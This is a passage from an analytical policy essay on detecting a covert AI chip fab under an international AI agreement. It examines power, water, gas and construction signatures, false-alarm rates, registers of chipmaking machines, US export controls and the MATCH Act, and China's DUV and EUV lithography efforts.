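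Pooling ordinary computers and phones is the least promising method. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Even a government could hardly borrow that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. That record will probably rise as methods improve, but phones would still have too little memory and connections that are too slow. A cheater might do better with gaming graphics cards, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks inspectors would easily detect anyone who bought and modified large numbers of them.

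A cheater who planned ahead would therefore probably hoard chips first and smuggle more while other countries were still making them. A secret fab makes the most sense for a state that expects the agreement to last a long time. A worldwide halt to production would leave smugglers without new chips, and hoarded chips would slowly wear out, so a secret fab would be one of the few ways to replace them.

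### When fewer chips are enough

All these comparisons depend on how many chips a dangerous project needs, and that number is falling. If better algorithms divide the computing needed for a given ability by g each year, then after t years a project that once needed N₀ chips needs:

N = N₀ / gᵗ

At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, g is about 3. A project that needs a million H100-equivalents today would need about 111,000 in two years, which is less than one year's production at the small fab. After five years it would need about 4,100, which the fab could make in under two weeks.

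By then, however, a cheater might not need the fab. If 10,000 H100-equivalents had escaped monitoring, they would be more than enough. A small fab matters most while a dangerous project needs more chips than a state can hide but no more than the fab can make in a few years. If inspectors missed only 10,000, that period might begin when the requirement fell below about half a million and end when it reached 10,000. With g at 3, it would last only about three and a half years, roughly as long as Rapidus took to set up its pilot line. A state that started building only when the period began would probably be too late. If inspectors missed 500,000, there might be no such period.

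Astral Codex Ten argues that this trend limits any agreement that relies on tracking chips. Once a university lab could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding enough computers to do it. It expects this within a few decades and cites it as one reason for Plan A to finish sooner. By the same account, the covert project would need somewhat more than a decade, so the hidden chips would become a problem first.

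An agreement could slow the trend by restricting research as well as chips, but it is unclear how well that would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites early evidence that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Limits on chips would barely affect that work. The institute proposes requiring developers to report any training run above 10²² operations, along with the code, so that inspectors could look for unapproved methods. Sixteen H100s could do that many operations in about 18 days. Such a rule might stop researchers from testing new ideas on a large scale with declared chips, but it would not affect the use of chips in a secret data centre.

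Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether a breakthrough could make large numbers of chips unnecessary. One thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, so a small laboratory was unlikely to find one. Plan A would slow progress in algorithms while letting declared computing power grow, because ideas leak to covert projects and chips mostly don't. If such restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, the requirement would take about eleven years to fall from a million H100-equivalents to 10,000, instead of about four. A small fab could then make the difference for nearly ten years, long enough for a state to build one after the agreement had begun.

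## Physical signs of an undeclared fab

A secret fab would have to go unnoticed for years, both during construction and while it made enough chips to matter. All that time it would draw power and water, give off heat and chemicals, and take deliveries. Most published figures for these signs describe large commercial fabs. Dividing a figure for a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month by 30 gives a rough estimate for one that starts 1,000. That estimate is probably too low, because a small fab still needs at least one of every essential machine, and its cleanroom needs clean air however few wafers are inside.

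### Buildings, air and heat

Large fabs are among the most conspicuous construction projects in the world. Gwern quotes Intel's description of building Fab 42, which required the largest land-based crane in existence. The crane arrived in about 250 truckloads. The project used 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bar and 21,000 tons of structural steel, and took about 10.5 million hours of work. One-thirtieth of those totals is 1,500 tons of steel and 350,000 hours, or about 175 people working for a year, which would be a fairly ordinary industrial building.

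Commercial satellites can already show details less than a metre across, according to Wasil and colleagues. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, think such images could be particularly important for checking nuclear disarmament from a distance. Scher and Thiergart give satellite monitoring of fab construction their top feasibility rating, but warn that images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. The same is likely true of small fabs. Intelligence agencies also have ways to detect underground construction, though these may not reveal what the space is for. Analysts at the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to find new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, but they already knew where to look.

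A fab's air handling is more distinctive than the building itself. Intel's Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet (about 37,000 m²) of cleanroom. If air flows down through all of it at 0.3 metres a second, the fans move about 11,000 cubic metres every second. A small fab would need to move at least 370 cubic metres a second. Most of this air recirculates, but fumes from the machines have to go outside through ducts and scrubbers, which clean them. A satellite or aircraft could photograph that equipment on the roof. Drug factories also have cleanrooms and scrubbers, so an analyst would need to know both industries well to tell them apart.

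Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat. Infrared satellites can measure this heat, and Baker mentions a simpler clue, a roof where snow does not settle in winter. Evidence from data centres suggests that small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling probably explains the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Four sites are a very small sample, and a fab has other equipment that a data centre lacks, but a small fab's power use would probably fall in the range where the program failed.

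### Electricity

Published figures for a fab's power demand vary widely. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) says a medium-sized fab uses as much electricity as 7,000 to 8,000 American homes, or about 9 MW. Gwern gives an old figure of 55 to 65 MW for one large fab. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) includes fabs among the roughly fifty American industrial sites that average 150 MW or more.

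The average demand of any fab is:

average kilowatts = wafers a year × kWh per wafer ÷ 8,760

If a 60 MW fab and a 150 MW fab each start 30,000 wafers a month, they use about 1,460 and 3,650 kWh per wafer, respectively. The number of wafers is an assumption, but it gives a plausible range. At those rates, a small fab that starts 12,000 wafers a year would average between 2 and 5 MW. Cleanroom fans and other equipment that never switches off could push it higher.

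A load of 2 MW is far too large for a home or a shop, but it is common in industry. Parshall was looking for small clusters of AI chips that share an electricity meter with a larger business, but the paper's inspection figures also imply that about 21,000 American sites average more than 1 MW and about 700 more than 16 MW. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly 9,000 sites above 2 MW and 3,000 above 5 MW. Analysts could check by name the group of about fifty sites that includes the largest fabs, but a small fab would be one of thousands.

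The pattern of power demand is more useful than the amount. A fab runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they close. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand and is about 0.5 for a typical business. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load factor usually above 0.9. That test would quickly rule out offices and shops, but fewer factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cold stores also draw steady power, as do legal fabs.

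Fabs also need an unusually reliable power supply. In 2010, according to Gwern, a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory fab cut the plant's output for the quarter by 20 per cent. A modest-sized building with its own substation and a lot of backup equipment would therefore deserve a closer look, though it might be a data centre.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads much smaller than a fab's. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. A small fab drawing 2 to 5 MW would use 50 to 250 times as much as one of those farms. That is roughly a third to three-quarters of the peak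 load on a typical American feeder, the line that carries power from a local substation to customers, so the fab's electricity company would almost certainly know about it.

But the power company might not tell anyone. BC Hydro wanted to catch the growers, while a government with a secret fab could order its utilities to keep quiet or falsify their data. Parshall's conclusions cover the domestic case, in which investigators can trust the measurements, and leave out sites that generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could probably generate a few megawatts off the grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other countries could try to obtain grid data by espionage, but expect coarse power measurements to reveal only large violations. Power monitoring would therefore work much better against a private company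 than against the state that runs the grid.

### Water, gases and chemicals

A single large fab can use up to 38 million litres of water a day, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. Intel's largest site in Oregon used 18.2 billion litres in a year, or about 50 million a day, according to *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025). Fabs turn much of this into ultrapure water for rinsing wafers. A fab using one-thirtieth of 38 million litres would need about 1.3 million a day, or half an Olympic swimming pool. A water company would notice a new customer of that size, but satellites cannot measure the flow through a buried pipe. An estimate of a fab's size from its water use alone would be very rough, because water use varies widely between chipmakers. The Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip used about 4 million litres a day in 2019, less than a thirtieth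 of what TSMC used, according to figures in *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (2022).

Most of the water leaves as waste, so a small fab might discharge up to 1.3 million litres a day. *Expert Assessment* says wafer processing involves roughly 300 chemicals, and the wastewater would carry traces of some of them. These include fluoride, from the hydrofluoric acid used to clean and etch wafers, and TMAH, which develops the resist after lithography. A sampler in a sewer or river downstream could detect both, unless the fab's own treatment plant had removed them. TMAH is the better clue because glassworks and aluminium smelters also release fluoride, although factories that make flat screens use TMAH too.

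Fabs use nitrogen in bulk to keep air and moisture away from the wafers. A very large fab using, say, 50,000 cubic metres an hour would normally have its own plant for separating nitrogen from air, with a tall column that satellites can easily see. A small fab would use about 1,700 cubic metres an hour, which two or three tankers of liquid nitrogen could deliver each day. Cameras or frequent satellite images could record the tanks and lorries, but hospitals and food factories have similar tanks, so the nitrogen sellers' records may be more useful than the images.

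Finally, fabs use fluorinated compounds as etching gases, cleaning gases, solvents and insulating fluids. *ForgetMeNot* (2025) models their use at an Intel fab and puts the insulating fluids at about 0.01 grams per square millimetre of chip. If that rate applied to the whole wafer, a small fab would use about 8.5 tonnes of these fluids a year and a large one about 250. These are modelled quantities for one group of compounds, not measured emissions.

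| Sign | Large fab | Small fab | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 45,000 tons of steel | 1,500 tons | Satellites and aircraft |
| Air handling | 11,000 m³ a second | 370 m³ a second | Images of rooftop equipment |
| Electricity | 60–150 MW | 2–5 MW | Grid meters; infrared satellites for the waste heat |
| Water supply | 38 million litres a day | 1.3 million litres a day | Water meters |
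| Waste water | Up to 38 million litres a day | Up to 1.3 million litres a day | Chemical samplers downstream |
| Nitrogen | 50,000 m³ an hour | 1,700 m³ an hour | Images of columns, tanks and lorries |
| Fluorinated fluids | 250 tonnes a year | 8.5 tonnes a year | Air and water samplers near the site |

### Tracing gases through the air

Fabs clean the machines that deposit films with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) and etch with carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄). They destroy most of what they use, but some escapes. Both gases last for centuries or longer in the atmosphere, so distant stations can measure them. AGAGE, an international network of such stations, does this several times a day. Scientists then use wind models to work out which region the gases probably came from.

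Scientists have used this method to detect a large violation of an environmental treaty. In 2019 they traced a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, to eastern China, and most of it to an area around two provinces. Investigators on the ground had to identify the individual factories. Even if a small fab released all 8.5 tonnes of the fluids in the *ForgetMeNot* estimate as gas, that would be less than one eight-hundredth of the CFC-11 rise.

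Legal sources of the same gases would make the fab even harder to find. Aluminium smelters release CF₄, and makers of flat screens use NF₃. *Expert Assessment* also reports that the chip industry's total emissions of fluorinated greenhouse gases have stayed level or risen as it has expanded. An atmospheric network might show that a country's declared factories could not account for its emissions, but only if the gap was large, and it could not locate one small fab.

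Nuclear inspectors also look for chemical traces, but theirs are much more informative. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with cloths, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle of uranium. Highly enriched uranium does not occur in nature, so one particle can contradict a state's account of its activities. A molecule of NF₃ from an AI chip fab is identical to one from a television factory, so detecting it does not show which kind of factory released it.

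Nuclear test monitoring is a closer match for an atmospheric network. Baker describes an international system of 300 stations that pick up sound waves and airborne particles, from which analysts infer where an explosion took place. But a fab leaks small amounts all year instead of producing one sudden, violent event. Sampling would be more useful close to a suspected site. A mixture of NF₃, TMAH and other chemicals in the air and drains there might show that somebody was making chips, though it would not show which chips.

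### A hundred false alarms

Even an accurate test gives misleading results when it searches thousands of innocent sites for one guilty one. Suppose analysts have 10,000 candidate sites, close to the number of American sites that average more than 2 MW, and exactly one is a secret fab. Their test combines images, heat and power data. It flags a real fab 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other sites. The probability that a flagged site is the fab is:

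P = s / (s + f · (N − 1))

Here s is the chance of flagging the real fab, f is the false-positive rate and N is the number of sites. The test flags about 100 innocent sites and an average of 0.95 real fabs, so P is 0.95/100.94, or about 0.9 per cent, and more than 99 per cent of the alarms are false.

Making the test more sensitive would hardly raise P. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that the IAEA's models aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. With 90 per cent sensitivity instead of 95, P would still be about 0.9 per cent. Reducing false positives would raise it much more. If the test wrongly flagged only one innocent site in a thousand, P would be nearly 9 per cent.

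A second test that was just as accurate, and whose errors were independent of the first's, would cut the 100 false alarms to one. A site that failed both tests would have a 47 per cent chance of being the fab, although the chance of catching the fab would fall to 90 per cent. Real signs are not independent, however. A chemical plant that draws steady power is also likely to use a lot of water, give off heat and have scrubbers on its roof, so it could fail every test just because it is a chemical plant.

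Analysts could also start with a shorter list by using satellite archives to check when each building went up. If only 900 of the sites had been built or substantially altered since the agreement began, a single test would give a P of nearly 10 per cent. The shorter list would miss a fab in an older building whose exterior had not changed. If a tip had already narrowed the search to 20 sites, P would be above 80 per cent.

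The test is still worth running, because it removes 99 per cent of the innocent sites from the list. Without it, inspectors would have to choose sites at random, which works much better for exposing a large network than for finding a single fab. Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year for two years would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a network of 130 small chip clusters among 235,000 possible hosts, since finding any one of them is enough. Finding a single fab among 10,000 sites with the same confidence would take 9,500 visits.

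Visiting the 100 or so flagged sites would be practical if states allowed it. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and anyone who got inside a fab would recognise it immediately. But Baker notes that, under its standard agreements, the IAEA can in practice demand a special inspection only if it already has credible evidence of a violation. An alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being right would not meet that standard. Baker says satellite images are typically only suggestive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes them among the less robust methods that can supplement stronger ones.

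### Whether Gwern was right

Gwern argued that fabs' special construction, use of power and water, and "sheer scale" would make it difficult to build a competitive one in secret. This still looks right for a large fab. A plant that averages 150 MW is one of about fifty industrial sites in the United States that use that much power, and it takes thousands of people years to build. A foreign intelligence agency could notice it without the local utility's help.

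The argument is much weaker for a small fab, because it depends on scale. A small fab would not be competitive in Gwern's commercial sense, but a state under a treaty might not need it to be. It would draw 2 to 5 MW and occupy a building of ordinary size, so its outward signs would be much like those of thousands of other factories. Scher and Thiergart also think that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, but a supply chain includes machines and materials, which may be harder to hide than the building.

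Gwern supports the claim by comparing fabs with illegal industries that do operate in secret, such as drug laboratories, whose chemistry is simple. But Gwern notes that heroin and cocaine, which require large amounts of raw material, are refined in lawless areas where cartels protect the laboratories. A state could protect a secret fab better than any cartel could, at least from the local police. The cannabis farms in British Columbia had no such protection, and their electricity use exposed them even though each was tiny compared with a small fab. Detection therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether the authorities want to find a site as on its size.

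The comparison does support Gwern's point about skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had chemical facilities that observers called sophisticated. But when it tried to make 1,000 assault rifles, it finished one working prototype. A fab is far more complicated than a rifle workshop, and a small one needs nearly the same range of expertise as a large one. The need for that expertise makes a secret fab less likely to work, but it doesn't make the building easier to see.

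Counterfeit electronics are the closer parallel. Some come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts, and Gwern also mentions dedicated factories that local authorities condone. Neither kind of factory is hidden. Similarly, if a treaty required states to declare only their AI chip fabs, an advanced line could operate in a plant that everyone believed was making older chips. The plant's cleanroom, steady power demand, nitrogen tanks and NF₃ would all have an innocent explanation. If states had to declare every fab, whatever it makes, an unexplained cleanroom would at least be evidence of a violation.

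## Tracking machines, parts and materials

A hidden fab could look like any other factory from outside, but its operators would need machines that few companies can make and a steady supply of parts and chemicals for years. Inspectors could therefore search for it through its suppliers. No international body tracks chipmaking machines this way. The nearest equivalent is the export controls that the United States and its allies use to limit what Chinese chipmakers can buy, so most of the evidence on tracking comes from attempts to enforce them.

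### Who sells what a fab needs

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed the chokepoints, the inputs that advanced chipmaking required and that only the United States and its allies sold. They included EUV machines, masks, photoresist, chip design software and the best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. China was spending little on replacing these inputs at the time. Of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies, 65 per cent went to fabs and only 8 per cent to machines and materials.

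China has since made most of its progress outside lithography. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), Chinese fabs bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share passed 40 per cent for etching and deposition machines and reached 25 per cent for measurement tools. For lithography it was 18 per cent, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. These figures come from China's semiconductor industry association and cover fabs of every kind, so they don't show whether anyone could make AI chips with Chinese machines alone.

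Some Chinese machines seem good enough for advanced work. Production lines for 5 nm chips use etching machines from AMEC, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). But a category such as etching machines can include both common and very rare types. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected AMEC to win the Chinese market for mature kinds of etching whatever Western governments did, while only Lam Research and Tokyo Electron could supply machines for the extremely cold etching used to make advanced flash memory. A fab for AI processors wouldn't need those machines.

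| Input | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes in late 2026 | When a fab needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML only | A prototype that has made no chips | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, with about 99% of the market | About five machines, still in testing | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Deposition and etching machines | Several, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Many, from Naura, AMEC and others | Once, then parts and servicing |
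| Inspection and measurement tools | Several, led by KLA | Some | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Masks | Specialist companies and chipmakers' own mask shops | SMIC evidently has masks for 7 nm chips | Once for each design, then replacements |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | A few, mostly Japanese | Under 1% of supply | Continuously |
| Nitrogen and etching gases | Many | Many | Continuously |
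| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | Empyrean and Primarius, though designers still rely on Western software | For each new design |

The photoresist figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The assessment of design software comes from a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also found that China makes almost no HBM because its main memory maker, CXMT, is not yet mass-producing it.

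A fab needs all of its essential inputs, so inspectors don't have to track every one. Nitrogen isn't worth tracking because it has too many sellers and too many innocent buyers. Immersion scanners and the resist used with them are much better candidates, since a state would struggle to get either without dealing with a handful of foreign companies. Design software also has few suppliers, but tracking it is less useful because a secret fab could reuse the design of a chip that a declared fab already makes.

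The notes to the treaty draft published with If Anyone Builds It suggest watching key inputs such as EUV machines. That would protect against a copy of TSMC's most advanced lines, but a small fab could make 7 nm chips without EUV, so the list would also need to include immersion DUV machines. The notes also recommend stricter limits on selling chipmaking machines than on selling chips. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, but a country that bought a production line and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

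### A register of machines

A register would list each important machine with its serial number, maker, owner and location. The maker would report every sale and the buyer would confirm delivery, so that a false report from one would conflict with the other's. Owners would also have to report when they moved, resold or scrapped a machine. Nuclear inspectors already receive similar reports, because the Additional Protocols require states to declare exports of certain nuclear equipment, but a register of chipmaking machines would have to cover domestic sales too.

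Inspectors could then check the total for each model:

machines made = machines in declared fabs + machines in storage or transit + machines scrapped

The count of machines would have to be almost perfect. ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, which would come to 1,300 over ten years, and a small fab could manage with one or two. An error of about 0.1 per cent, which would be trivial in a register of chips, could therefore hide all the advanced lithography machines a secret fab needed.

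Random sampling is a poor way to find one missing machine or one hidden fab, but 1,300 machines are few enough to check every one. A large fab has many scanners in the same cleanroom, so an inspector already there to examine the machines' tags could confirm dozens in a day. Counting every machine once a year would take much less work than the IAEA's field inspections.

Service visits could provide information between counts. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, often by the manufacturer's engineers. An engineer replacing a part could also record the machine's serial number, its location and the number of wafers exposed since the last visit. This would cost little because the engineer is already there. However, suppliers would be reporting on their own customers. ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, so it would have a reason to avoid questioning customers there unless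 the treaty required it to.

The machines could also send regular messages with their location and a count of exposures. Anyone who moved a scanner to a secret fab would presumably disconnect it, so inspectors would need to investigate lost connections. If each of the 1,300 machines lost its connection by accident once a year, inspectors would have about 25 such cases to look into every week. Many fabs would also object to any outside connection, to protect their trade secrets. A sealed counter that visiting engineers read in person would reveal less, but a missing machine might then go unnoticed for months.

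### Why repeat purchases give more away

A state has to buy a scanner only once, and it might get away with it. Keeping the scanner running takes many more purchases. If each purchase has a chance q of attracting attention, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of k purchases does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the chance that any one purchase is noticed, is 2 per cent, the purchase of a single machine would probably go unnoticed. A fab that took a delivery every month for three years would make 36 purchases and have a 52 per cent chance of being noticed at least once. With weekly deliveries over the same three years, the chance would be 96 per cent.

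The formula exaggerates the advantage of watching repeat purchases because it treats them as independent. A state that had found a discreet supplier would go back to it, and each delivery that passed without trouble would suggest that the next would too. But a long series also helps investigators in another way, since a single exposed delivery could lead them to the invoices for all the earlier ones.

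Photoresist is a good material to watch because most resists expire within about a year, so a state couldn't buy ten years' supply before an agreement began. If each exposure uses 2 ml, the small fab's 80,000 exposures a month would take 160 litres of resist, which would fit in one large drum. A delivery that small wouldn't show up in satellite images, but the makers of immersion resist might notice the order, since they sell to a limited number of fabs and know roughly how much each one uses.

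A secret fab might draw on a declared fab's supply of resist instead of buying it under its own name. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the declared fab's purchases with its output. At the same 2 ml per exposure, a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month would use 4,800 litres, so the missing 160 litres would be 3.3 per cent of the total. That would be difficult to detect, because test wafers, repeated steps and expired bottles use up resist too. An unexplained excess of 3 per cent in several unrelated materials at once would be more suspicious, though a growing fab building up its stocks might show the same pattern.

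The audit would work much better on a declared fab that understated its production. A fab that made 25,000 wafers a month but declared 20,000 would use 25 per cent more of nearly everything than its declared output would require.

Parts and servicing may matter even more than chemicals. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if the United States cut off sales and servicing of all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". They were arguing for tighter controls, and Chinese fabs have since had two years to store parts and train their own engineers, so six months is probably too short now. But a secret fab with one scanner would be more vulnerable than those fabs, because it would have no second scanner to strip for parts or to use while the first awaited repair.

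### What the House committee found

Export controls have so far tracked machines badly. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the leading foreign toolmakers, including ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among these toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

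Most of these purchases were legal. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to all of China since 2019, and no customer there has ever bought one. But many other chokepoint machines are off limits only to certain Chinese chipmakers, and suppliers can ship them to anyone else in China. The committee wants to keep China behind in AI, so it has a reason to stress the gaps in the controls, but the size of the purchases is good evidence for its point.

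American export rules also did not fully cover machines that American companies made abroad. Patel and colleagues described an etching chamber, needed for the newest 2 nm transistors, that Lam Research could not send to an advanced Chinese fab from its factories in the United States. It could legally send the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia if no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. A register that relied on the country of export would miss such sales, which is a good reason to have the maker report every machine by serial number.

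Once a machine is in China, American officials have trouble finding out where it goes. They need the Chinese authorities' permission to visit, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort them, according to a letter that the committee quotes. A month's notice would give the owner time to move even a scanner.

A new fab can also stock up on machines before any government restricts it. The committee gives the example of Huali Microelectronics, which Reuters reported was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. Huali's fab was not on the Entity List, and US allies had not restricted it either. The committee warns that by the time governments agree such a fab is advanced, it may already have everything it needs.

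The committee is also concerned about servicing. It cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. The upgrades were enough to sustain production of 7 nm chips, including AI chips, without any new restricted machines.

### The MATCH Act

The committee's main remedy is the MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the original bill would have banned selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the machines they already had. The Netherlands and Japan would have had 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they didn't, the United States could have imposed its own restrictions on foreign machines that contain American technology.

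In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

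It was unclear whether the defence bill would include the act until the text came out. Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was on the way to Washington to lobby against it. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill with the act included. Former White House official Chris McGuire said lawmakers had softened the act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

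A ban on servicing would help slow Chinese chipmaking, but it could make machines harder to track. Fabs that can't get service from ASML will rely more on outside engineers and unofficial parts, which wouldn't appear in any register. An inspection regime would do better to let the manufacturers' engineers keep servicing the machines and require them to report what they find. It would also need the Dutch government's cooperation to get ASML's records. The Dutch government insists that it should decide what Dutch companies export, and a long dispute with Washington over that would make its cooperation harder to get.

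### Machines that trackers could miss

The register would be least complete for machines resold before it began. Immersion scanners have been on sale for nearly twenty years, and some have had several owners, so a list of new sales would leave out many machines that can still do advanced work. ASML's sales and service records would be the obvious place to start, but the company may not know where a scanner went after its first owner resold it.

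The second-hand trade in chipmaking equipment is open and fairly large. International banks regularly auction older equipment, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and older ASML equipment was listed on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. Chains of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. A treaty could require sellers to report such sales, and auction houses would probably comply. This requirement would be harder to apply to parts, because someone who breaks up a registered scanner can sell its lenses, stages and lasers separately, so the register would have to track the most important components as well as whole machines.

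Domestic toolmaking is a bigger problem in the long run, because a state that makes its own scanners doesn't need foreign sellers. Potkin (2026) reported in July that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes the first five machines as already delivered, but Potkin expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in the year.

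Commercially, this is a minor threat to ASML. Five machines are less than 4 per cent of what ASML installs in a year. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28 nm chips in a single exposure and reach 7 nm with several, but nobody has shown it in public or released figures for its speed or alignment. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier version, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008.

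Five machines are more than a small secret fab would need, since two would be enough for 1,000 wafers a month even at half the 150 exposures an hour assumed earlier. The 20 planned for 2027 could supply the lithography for ten such fabs, but only if they work reliably with little help from engineers who have seen the same faults elsewhere. Even so, a treaty that tracked only ASML's machines could be out of date by the time it was signed.

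These Chinese scanners still depend on critical components from Japan. According to Tom's Hardware, delays at the Japanese suppliers limited 2026 output to about five machines. For now, trackers could estimate how many China is making by counting imported components. But China has strong reasons to replace those components with its own, and once it did, inspectors would have to be in the factories where it makes the scanners.

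### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's most ambitious attempt to make its own machines was secret for most of a decade. In December 2025, Reuters revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names with matching identity cards. They finished the machine in early 2025, after a six-year government effort in which Huawei coordinated a network of companies and institutes. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, many times the space of ASML's version, which is about the size of a school bus.

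The team built its prototype EUV machine from parts, so no one had to smuggle in a complete one. It salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. A register of components might have caught some of this, whereas a register of whole machines would have missed it all. But a component register would be limited by what makers know about where their parts have gone, and Canon said that it was not aware of such reports.

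When Reuters described the prototype, it was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. The team's main difficulty was that it couldn't get mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to chips on sale, but it had no existing machine to copy.

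By August 2026, the prototype had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Teams elsewhere in China were working on better light sources. One at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 W, compared with roughly 600 W in ASML's production machines. In October the startup Langdao Silex unveiled a source that it said used 90 per cent Chinese components. It produced only 15 W and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026).

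Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed Korean specialists who saw political motives in China's announcements of EUV progress. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China wanted to persuade Washington that US controls were pointless. Experts doubted that China could develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Even if they are right, a secret fab could use a machine that isn't commercially viable.

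If exposure speed depended only on the power of the light, a scanner that exposes 180 wafers an hour at 600 W would expose 30 an hour at 100 W, or about 21,600 exposures a month running nonstop. That would be just enough for 1,000 wafers a month if each chip had 20 EUV layers. At 15 W, it would be enough for about 160. These estimates are generous because the light would also have to be clean and steady, and the mirrors would have to be good enough to use it. Even so, the light source is closer to what a small fab needs than the comparison with ASML suggests.

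### The centrifuges that reached Fordow

Nuclear inspectors have already encountered machines they could not trace, because nobody was watching the factories that make them. In 2024, IAEA inspectors at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, watched lorries arrive with advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had told them that it would install hundreds more. But the inspectors had no idea where the centrifuges had come from, according to an official cited in Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

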